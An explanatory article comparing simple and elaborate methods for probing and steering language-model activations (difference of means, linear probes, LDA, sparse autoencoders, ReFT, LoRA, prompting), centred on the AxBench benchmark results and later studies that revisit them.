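# Why simple baselines keep matching sophisticated model-steering and probing methods

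## What are probes and steering vectors, and which methods count as simple?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as the topic of a passage or the truth of a statement, from the numbers the model computes while producing the next token. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to those numbers as the model runs, to change what it writes. Both come from interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. AI safety researchers hope to use them to detect or suppress deception in models.

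Methods for building probes and steering vectors range from subtracting one average from another to training a second neural network on the language model's internals. The elaborate methods often do no better than the simple ones. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on two small Google models, and subtracting averages beat sparse autoencoders, the best-known elaborate method, at both detecting concepts and steering. Forecasting researchers have argued for some sixty years about a similar pattern, in which simple formulas predict about as well as sophisticated ones.

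### Activations

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In the small models that *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers, each activation has between 2,048 and 2,560 numbers, or coordinates. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the successive vectors for a token as a stream that each layer reads from and writes to, so a change at a middle layer affects the output. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. In their example, the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal" produce the same activation at "bar", because the words that settle its meaning come later. For the same reason, a detector for the Golden Gate Bridge is unlikely to identify the bridge at the token "Golden". Researchers usually score every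 token and then combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest.

Nearly all the methods below rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Some researchers contest it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering can work under a weaker version, in which the structure is roughly linear in enough places.

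Finding a direction for a concept requires some texts that include the concept and some that don't. Wu and colleagues use the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. For each concept, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 72 replies that included it, and took 72 ordinary replies from the model under study. They then recorded the activations at one layer for all 144 texts.

### Three linear probes

The difference of means is the average activation on texts with the bridge, $\mu_1$, minus the average on texts without it, $\mu_0$:

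$$w_{\text{DoM}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

To detect the bridge in a new activation $h$, one takes the dot product $w_{\text{DoM}} \cdot h$: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. To steer, one replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_{\text{DoM}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a strength that the researcher picks. The method must estimate two averages and nothing else, and it treats each coordinate separately.

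The choice of texts without the concept matters. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) separates contrasts between opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, from contrasts between presence and absence. A bridge has no opposite, so its contrast has to be between presence and absence. If every text with the bridge has a matched partner without it, the difference of means equals the average of the paired differences. If no partners exist, a common substitute is to subtract the average over the whole dataset from $\mu_1$, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. When a share $p$ of the examples contain the concept, this gives $(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, a shorter vector in the same direction as the difference of means.

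A logistic regression probe also ends in a single direction, but an optimiser finds it. The probe turns an activation into a probability,

$$P(\text{bridge} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Most researchers add an L2 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. The probe must estimate one weight per coordinate plus the intercept, all jointly, since the best value of one weight depends on the others. With 400 training examples in more than 2,000 dimensions, as in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the probe can fit its training labels perfectly. Many different directions would do so, and the penalty decides among them.

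Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference of means and corrects it:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the table of how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The formula follows from assuming that each class's activations form a Gaussian cloud and that both clouds have the same shape. As *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) explains, the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely whether or not the concept is present. But for 2,048 coordinates, the covariance matrix contains 2,098,176 separate numbers to estimate, and with fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Practitioners then use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

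### A worked example

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two coordinates. Two texts about the bridge give the activations (5, 1) and (5, 5), and two texts about other things give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The bridge texts average (5, 3) and the others average (1, 1), so the difference of means is (4, 2).

Used as a detector, this vector scores each activation as four times its first coordinate plus twice its second. The bridge texts score 22 and 30, and the others score 2 and 10. A natural cut-off is 16, the score of (3, 2), the point halfway between the two averages. All four texts fall on the correct side. A new text with the activation (2, 5) scores 18, so the detector classifies it as a text about the bridge.

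LDA puts the new text in the other class. Within the classes, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, and the two don't vary together, so multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix divides each coordinate of (4, 2) by its variance. This gives an LDA direction of (4, 0.5). The new text scores 10.5, below the cut-off of 13 set by the halfway point. Which method is right depends on whether the second coordinate really is that noisy, and the evidence is thin because all of its variation comes from two texts. The same problem, on a larger scale, is one possible explanation for why the simpler method so often does about as well.

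To steer the non-bridge activation (2, 1), we add a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference of means. At half strength, $\alpha = 0.5$, it becomes (4, 2) and its score rises from 10 to 20, past the cut-off. At full strength, $\alpha = 1$, it becomes (6, 3) and scores 30, the same as the highest-scoring bridge text. Full strength also moves the average non-bridge activation (1, 1) exactly onto the average bridge activation (5, 3). A negative $\alpha$ pushes activations away from the concept.

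Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because many researchers first rescale the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues did this, then tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of their test instructions, and reported its score on the other half. As they increased the strength, every steered model followed the user's instructions less closely. The toy arithmetic doesn't include this effect. It shows that the detector's score changes, but whether the text also changes depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector.

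Wu and colleagues trace difference of means to 2016, when Larsen and colleagues used it to find directions for visual attributes in image generators. In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered language models using the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and in 2024 Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many examples. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark proposed difference of means as a probe that needs no optimisation. They found that it was about as accurate as logistic regression at telling true statements from false ones, and that its directions had more causal influence on the model's output. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark on linguistic tasks, included it as a standard method alongside LDA and trained probes.

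### Scoring a detector

Most of the comparisons between probes use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive example above every negative one gives 1.

If the new text that the toy detector scored 18 was about the Brooklyn Bridge, the detector has raised a false alarm. Its AUROC is still 1, because both Golden Gate texts outscore all three of the others. Now suppose we add a third Golden Gate text with the activation (1, 5), which scores only 14. Of the nine possible pairs of a Golden Gate text and another text, the detector orders eight correctly and misorders only the pair with scores 14 and 18, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

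AUROC therefore measures ordering, and it depends on neither the cut-off nor how rare the concept is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bridge texts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 texts, 100 of them about the bridge, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 by mistake. Most of its flags would be wrong, but the AUROC would not show this. Wu and colleagues tested for this problem by adding 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and scoring the detectors with a measure that does count false alarms. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

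The Brooklyn text also illustrates distribution shift, a difference between the data someone fits a method on and the data they use it on. A detector that has only seen the Golden Gate Bridge contrasted with recipes and tax advice may have learned to detect bridges, landmarks or San Francisco instead. Wu and colleagues included such a shift in their test. Their training data had only ordinary negatives, while their evaluation data also had hard negatives, texts that use a related word in an unrelated sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative could be a passage about a dental bridge.

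### Sparse autoencoders

All of the probes so far need labelled examples of the concept, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary, each called a latent. In the best-known case, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

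An SAE has two halves. The encoder gives each latent $i$ a value,

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those values,

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's own encoder and decoder directions, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

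The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes every active latent, so the solution with the lowest loss leaves most of them at zero. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of a dictionary of up to 34 million. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

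Training does not label the latents, so people, or more often language models, label them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each latent is most active. One latent in the largest dictionary had its highest values almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 texts per latent matched the description. Texts with strong activations matched well and those with weak activations less so. The bridge latent, for example, also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist sights. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, is more critical, arguing that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this latent is active, and that a name taken from the strongest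 examples "gives a false sense of security". Jørgensen and Hansen match latents to the tags that users had put on forum posts instead of using labels written by a language model.

To detect the bridge with an SAE, one reads off the value $f_i(h)$ of the bridge latent. To steer, one can add its decoder direction $d_i$ to the activation, exactly as with a difference of means. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the latent, which means fixing its value at some number $a$ and putting back whatever part of the activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the one latent cancels, which leaves

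$$h' = h + (a - f_i(h))\, d_i$$

Clamping is thus equivalent to adding a steering vector whose strength depends on how active the latent already was. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum made Claude begin to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public try a steered version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if you asked this version how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

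### Training and prompting

Several competing methods learn the change to the model through training. A supervised steering vector is added in the same way as before, but an optimiser chooses the vector that makes the model most likely to write the example replies. Representation finetuning (ReFT) trains a small, restricted edit to the activations at chosen layers. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, limits the edit to one direction and trains it jointly for detection and steering.

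Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user asks for the concept in words or, in Wu and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction that goes before the user's question. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model specifically to follow instructions.

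### Three senses of "simple"

People call a method simple when it fits few parameters, needs little computation, or assumes little about how the model works inside. A method can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. The table assumes a model with 2,048 coordinates per activation. It leaves out the steering strength, which is one more number to choose for any method that steers by adding a vector.

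| Method | Numbers to estimate | Computation | Presumption about the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | None beyond running the model | None |
| Difference of means | 4,096 (two averages) | One pass over the examples | The concept has a direction |
| Logistic regression | 2,049 | A short iterative fit | A flat boundary separates the classes |
| LDA | About 2.1 million | One pass and a matrix inversion | Both classes are Gaussian clouds of one shape |
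| LoRA (rank 4, one square matrix) | 16,384 | Training through the whole model | None |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | About 66 million, shared by all concepts | Heavy, but only once | Activations are sparse sums of dictionary directions |

LDA takes little compute but needs a lot of data. LoRA requires no assumptions about directions or concepts, but it takes far more compute than computing an average. An SAE looks like the worst option on every count for a single concept, but one SAE can serve many. Templeton and colleagues stress that the dictionary is trained only once, after which a few well-chosen prompts are enough to find a latent, whereas a probe may need its own dataset for each concept. They also tried subtracting activations using only the few examples with which they had found their latents. In most cases the resulting directions failed to steer the model as expected, so the difference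 of means needs a reasonable number of examples.

Such datasets are now very cheap, though. Wu and colleagues estimate that a dataset of 144 examples for one concept costs about 0.8 cents, or roughly 130 dollars for 16,000 concepts. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all of the latents in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model did. Ostermann and colleagues, who rate families of methods on the published evidence, rate difference-based steering well for data and compute efficiency and dictionary methods poorly.

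From here on, "simple" means having few fitted parameters, counting every quantity a method has to estimate along the way. This definition allows a comparison with forecasting, where complex methods are usually suspected of failing because they estimate more numbers than the data can pin down. It makes LDA less simple than its one-line formula suggests. SAEs need more care, because their millions of weights are learned from unlabelled text, which is plentiful. The labelled examples are only needed to pick one latent out of 16,000. That choice takes about 14 bits of information, so by this measure an SAE needs less information from the labels than a difference of means does.

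## Which steering methods win when all face the same test?

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because no existing benchmark compared these methods directly. It has two tasks. In the detection task, a method scores texts by how strongly they contain a concept. In the steering task, a method has to bring the concept into a model's replies while the model still answers the user's questions. The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the methods work at a single layer, and the benchmark covers layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger.

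### Where the concepts and the texts come from

The concepts are labels of SAE latents. Google's Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2, and the website Neuronpedia shows a machine-written label for each latent, such as "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues drew 500 of these labels for each of the four layers. This choice seems to favour SAEs, since every concept in the test already has an SAE latent that supposedly represents it.

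GPT-4o-mini classified each concept as prose, code or mathematics, then wrote 72 replies containing the concept, all to instructions of that kind. Gemma's 72 ordinary replies answer instructions of all three kinds, and every concept shares them, so they don't have to be generated again for each one. To make the hard negatives, GPT-4o-mini first listed words related to the concept and kept those with more than one meaning. For apple trees, one such word could be "branch", and a hard negative could be a reply about the nearest branch of a bank.

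GPT-4o-mini wrote all the training texts that contain the concept, and Gemma wrote all those that don't, so a method could separate the two classes by style alone. That shortcut would not work on the hard negatives in the evaluation data, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

### How a reply earns its score

For the steering task, the model answers instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of requests for testing chatbots. GPT-4o-mini then gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: one for how clearly the concept is present ($c$), one for how well the reply addresses the instruction ($i$) and one for fluency ($f$). The total is their harmonic mean,

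$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

and it is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

Suppose a user asks for job interview tips while a researcher steers the model towards apple trees. A fluent, useful reply that mentions an orchard once in passing might get 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other qualities. Its harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly less than the ordinary average of 1.67. A fluent essay about orchards that ignores the question gets 2 for the concept, 0 for answering the request and 2 for fluency. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. Good interview tips that don't mention apples also get 0. Steering too weakly is therefore penalized as much as steering too hard, and a method earns points only for replies that have all three qualities.

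Each reported score is based on five instructions for each of 500 concepts, or 2,500 replies per layer. Random mistakes by the judge should mostly cancel out over that many replies, but a consistent preference for one kind of text would remain. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish undergraduates, who gave somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some of the ratings. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods, but they did find replies that plainly contained the concept and that the judge still scored 0 for it.

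The choice of steering strength is probably a bigger source of noise, since it is based on only five instructions per concept. Scoring the chosen strength on five other instructions avoids inflating the result, but the strength may still be a poor choice. Prompting has no strength to choose, so it doesn't lose performance this way.

### Detection: counting words is nearly enough

The table gives each method's average over the four layers. A dash means that the method has no score for that task.

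| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

Difference of means has the highest detection score, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it, the linear probe and ReFT-r1. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which gives scores by layer, ranks ReFT-r1 first at three of the four layers. Its average is lower only because of a weak score of 0.869 at layer 31 of the larger model. Prompting, in this task, meant having GPT-4o-mini read the text and rate how strongly the concept was present. It came within about 0.01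 of the best methods without using any training examples.

The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.914, even though it only counts how often each word occurs in a text and uses neither word order nor Gemma's activations. Given one text with the concept and one without, it ranks the wrong text higher 8.6% of the time. Difference of means, which does use the activations, makes this mistake 5.8% of the time, so reading the model's internals removes only about a third of the errors left by counting words.

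Surface cues are therefore enough for most of this task. The hard negatives were supposed to prevent that, but a reply about a bank branch is likely to also mention accounts and loans, which a word counter can use. The probes may well detect something more abstract than vocabulary, but a high score on this test is no evidence that they do. The test also leaves the better methods very little room to score higher than one another, so a tie between a simple and a sophisticated detector on AxBench is weak evidence of how they would compare on a harder problem.

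### Steering: a different order

The methods' scores differ much more on steering than on detection, and the ranking changes. The linear probe, which nearly tied for first place on detection, falls well below the SAE. A later section covers why a direction that detects a concept so well steers so badly.

The absolute scores are low. Because each rating is 0, 1 or 2, a reply's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Every nonzero score is at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least 76% of the replies steered with a difference of means scored zero. The share is at least 83% for the SAE and at least 90% for the linear probe. Even with prompting, at least 10% of the replies scored zero.

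The training data may have lowered the score of difference of means in AxBench, but it doesn't explain most of the gap with the other methods. The average of GPT-4o-mini's replies minus the average of Gemma's contains a difference in writing style as well as the concept, and adding that style difference to the activations can't help. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem in experiments on the same two Gemma models by having one model write both replies to each instruction, one with the concept and one without. On the smaller Gemma model, difference of means still raised the concept rating by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.68 for ReFT-r1 and 0.96 for a prompt.

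LoReFT, the best method after prompting, is a form of representation finetuning that edits the activations of the user's prompt. At each layer where it operates, it computes

$$h' = h + (hW_1 + b - hW_2)\,W_2^{\top}$$

The term $hW_2$ gives the activation's position along four learned directions, $hW_1 + b$ gives a new position, and the edit moves the activation from the first position to the second. LoReFT's edit therefore depends on the activation, unlike a steering vector, which adds the same vector every time. Wu and colleagues applied LoReFT at four layers, which requires about 66,000 fitted numbers per concept for a model with 2,048 coordinates per activation.

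On the smaller model, LoReFT roughly matched prompting, scoring 0.701 at layer 10 and 0.722 at layer 20, compared with 0.698 and 0.731 for prompting. On the larger model, prompting scored much higher, at about 1.07 compared with 0.77 for LoReFT.

### How ReFT-r1 learns to detect and to steer

Difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 each produce a single vector $w$ and steer at test time by adding a multiple of it to the activations. ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as difference of means and more than five times as well as the probe. The number of fitted parameters can't explain this gap, because in a model with 2,048 coordinates ReFT-r1 fits 2,048 numbers, one fewer than a probe with an intercept and half as many as the two averages behind a difference of means. The three methods differ in what they fit the vector to.

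ReFT-r1 begins like a probe. It gives the activation $h_j$ at each token $j$ of a training text a score,

$$a_j = \max(0,\; h_j \cdot w)$$

It then takes the $k$ highest scores in the text, averages them, and uses the result as the steering strength for every token:

$$h_j' = h_j + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \in \text{top } k} a_m\right) w$$

With these altered activations in place, the language model predicts the text token by token. Training adjusts $w$ to minimise

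$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \notin \text{top } k} a_j$$

The first term is small when the altered model assigns high probability to the training text. The second penalizes every score outside the top $k$, with weight $\lambda$.

If a text has four tokens with scores 0, 0.5, 3 and 5, and $k$ is 2, the top two scores average 4, so ReFT-r1 adds $4w$ to the activation at every token. The penalty pushes the remaining nonzero score, 0.5, towards zero.

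Detection and steering are tied together because the detection scores set the steering strength. If $w$ points in a direction that makes texts about apple trees more likely, then raising the scores on such texts adds more of $w$ and reduces the loss further. A direction that recognises apple trees but doesn't make those texts more likely doesn't reduce the first term of the loss. The penalty keeps the scores near zero on most tokens, which makes them usable for detection. A linear probe's training has no equivalent of the first term, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

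Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that learning detection and steering together may be the best approach. Their comparison seemed to support this, because a supervised steering vector, which learns only from the language-modelling part of the objective, scored close to zero. But they had tuned the methods' training settings on detection scores, which is a poor way to tune for steering. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained such a vector with better settings and varied the steering strength during training. It scored between 0.57 and 0.79, beating ReFT-r1's earlier scores at all four layers. So the joint objective may matter less than training the vector on the model's output, which both methods do.

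### What the title claims

AxBench is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". In detection, difference of means beats the sparse autoencoder (SAE) by a wide margin, 0.942 to 0.695. In steering, its lead is much narrower, 0.239 to 0.165 on a scale that goes up to 2, and at layer 31 of the larger model the scores are only 0.158 and 0.140. In direct comparisons with the SAE, counting a tie as half a win, difference of means wins 58.7% of the time and ReFT-r1 wins 81.8%.

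Not all simple methods beat SAEs. The linear probe and principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which activations on texts with the concept vary most, both steer worse than the SAE. Principal component analysis scored 0.105 for steering, and its detection score of 0.652 is also below the SAE's. The title's claim holds for prompting and difference of means, on these two models and this kind of concept. It isn't evidence that simplicity makes a method steer well. Difference of means beats the SAE but scores less than half as much as ReFT-r1 and about a quarter as much as prompting.

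The SAE's poor detection score also depends heavily on how one picks the latent. Wu and colleagues caution that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards individual tokens and often miss more abstract ideas. Labels can also be wrong, and in this benchmark a wrong label hurts only the SAE. Suppose a latent labelled "terms related to apple trees" really responds to fruit in general. Every other method still learns from texts about apple trees, and the judge still looks for apple trees, but the SAE must detect and steer with a latent for fruit in general. Taking the concepts from the SAE can therefore lower the SAE's scores, even though it appears to give the SAE an advantage.

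To see how much the latents' labels mattered, Wu and colleagues also ignored them and picked the latent that best separated training examples with the concept from those without it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, most of the way to the difference of means, so the dictionary usually contained a latent that followed the concept, but often not the one with the matching label. Steering didn't improve (0.165 before, 0.157 after). SAE directions may be bad at steering however one picks them, or detection may be the wrong criterion for picking a latent to steer with. Later leaderboard entries support the second explanation, since SAEs score about 0.5 on the larger model when latents are selected for their effect on the output.

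Choosing latents with labelled examples also gives up part of an SAE's appeal, which is that it works without labels. Wu and colleagues trained both difference of means and ReFT-r1 on about 16,000 concepts and released the results as dictionaries the size of an SAE's, so SAEs are no longer the only way to serve many concepts at once. An SAE can still find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but AxBench doesn't measure this because it starts from a list of named concepts.

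### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Jørgensen and Hansen complain that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, and the scores fit that explanation. Averaged over two layers, prompting scores 1.07 on the larger Gemma model and 0.71 on the smaller one. Difference of means scores 0.24 on both, and ReFT-r1 does slightly worse on the larger model. One would expect this pattern if prompting draws on an ability that grows with the model and adding a vector doesn't. However, two models are few to base a trend on, and the layers differ as well. Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation for why prompting did so well in their comparison of 23 methods. No activation-editing method in that comparison introduced the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere.

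Prompting also had help from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the instruction for each concept and also rated the replies. A model might give higher ratings to text that follows its own instructions. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler prompt, a fixed sentence with the name of the concept filled in. On the smaller model, this raised the concept rating by 0.77 points, compared with 0.96 for a prompt written by a language model and 0.31 for difference of means, so the fixed sentence kept most of prompting's lead over difference of means.

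How much it matters that models are trained to follow prompts depends on what the steering is for. Someone who only wants a chatbot to talk about apple trees should write a prompt, and the training makes no difference to them. For a researcher who wants to know whether a direction inside the model controls a concept, prompting is hardly a substitute, because it doesn't test any direction. In safety work, researchers often steer activations because instructions might fail, for instance when a user tells the model to ignore them. AxBench doesn't include such cases, but Wu, Yu and colleagues later tried some, and a trained steering vector held up better than a prompt placed before the user's message.

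The complaint doesn't explain why SAEs score so low, however, because ReFT-r1 doesn't rely on an instruction either. It adds one vector at one layer, as an SAE latent can, and scores more than three times as high.

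## Can elaborate steering methods overtake the simple ones once they are better built?

Some SAE researchers responded to AxBench by arguing that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong latents. Others looked for better ways to compute or apply a steering vector without SAEs. Both groups report scores well above those of the difference of means, but often with a new judge, new concepts or extra tuning.

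### Latents that read and latents that write

An SAE latent that recognises a concept in a text may do little to make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the effect on writing with an output score. They begin by passing the latent's decoder direction through the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and look for whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $V$ and probability $p$, they compute

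$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the model without steering. The calculation takes about six seconds per latent and needs no texts about the concept.

One latent, whose favoured tokens are all forms of "hair", has an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Another latent responds reliably to the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word were always "primary". Latents like the "hair" one are most common in the last third of the layers, and latents like the "primary" one are most common in the first half.

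For the AxBench test, they dropped every latent whose output score fell below a threshold. The table shows their results on the larger Gemma model next to scores from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
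| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's SAE scores. Relative to their own unfiltered rerun, the filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun already accounted for three quarters of the gain over AxBench's score.

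They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They also scored replies differently, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They averaged each rating over the replies and then took the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages. For example, steering towards apple trees might produce two fluent replies, an essay on orchards that ignores the question and a good answer that never mentions apples. Both replies score 0 under AxBench's method. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it favours the SAE over the other methods, whose scores came from AxBench.

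The filter also changes which concepts count, because it drops a concept from the average when its latent fails. The output score helps researchers identify latents that won't steer, but it doesn't supply replacements. The filtered SAE score therefore covers only concepts with a responsive latent, while the difference of means had to handle all 500. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts were left. The difference of means might well score higher on those concepts too, because a concept with a clear set of favoured words is probably easy for any method. Looser thresholds at layer 20 gave only 0.325 to 0.373, so most of the gain there depends on the strictest selection.

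*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) comes closer to a remedy. Large dictionaries often split one concept across several latents, and picking those with the highest statistical scores works poorly. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe tend to steer about as well as one another, so the paper proposes including these neighbours. The proposed method therefore relies on a probe, which is one of the simple methods.

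### Latents labelled from forum tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, counted the latent as "on" if the share passed a threshold, and compared the result with the tags. The match score was

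$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts with both the tag and the latent on, $FP$ the number with only the latent on, and $FN$ the number with only the tag. The weight $w$ treats every tag as if it appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag that really appears on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times, which favours latents that are active almost exclusively on posts with the tag. They then removed rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and label.

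On several forums, the chosen latents steered the larger Gemma model about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, scoring around 0.6. Prompting did better still. It also scored higher with these labels than with AxBench's, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the machine-written labels.

The comparison with LoRA is therefore uneven. LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, not the new labels, and if the new labels helped prompting, they would probably also help LoRA and the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen conclude in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting was the only simple baseline they ran on the new labels, and it scored higher than the SAEs.

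Keeping 50 pairs also makes the task easier. AxBench fixes its concepts before any method runs, so an SAE is tested on every concept, whether or not it has a good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen choose the concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. Their control experiment suggests that this matters. The chosen latents steered better than random ones when both had their original Neuronpedia labels, so better labels can't explain the difference. The output score wasn't the main cause either, since removing it from the pipeline made only a modest difference. The results are good evidence that some latents steer well and that forum tags can be used to find them, but they don't show whether the dictionary has a usable latent for a particular concept that someone needs.

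Wu and colleagues report that they chose AxBench's steering strengths separately for every concept and method, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents and present their own choice of a strength for each pair as an improvement. The two studies actually differ in the amount of data used to choose a strength. Jørgensen and Hansen's choices should be less noisy because they used 15 instructions at a time, while AxBench used five. They also reran 100 random latents with the Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's, which suggests that AxBench's tuning of the strength wasn't what had held the SAEs back.

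Latents do need different steering strengths. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the strength a latent needs depends partly on how closely similar decoder directions crowd around its own. The rank correlation reached about 0.55 in absolute value, so a researcher could use crowding to narrow the search for the right strength but would still have to search. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a latent would steer at all.

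The gain may not carry over to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs but could not steer it well.

### Replies that the judge misread

Jørgensen and Hansen think the judge wrongly gave some replies a concept score of 0. Such replies include a house made of text characters, which the model built from the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, when steered towards "training". When steered towards "cavalry" and asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat", the model began writing about a horse that was ready to eat. When steered towards "Spain", it wrote a block of code with a Spanish comment.

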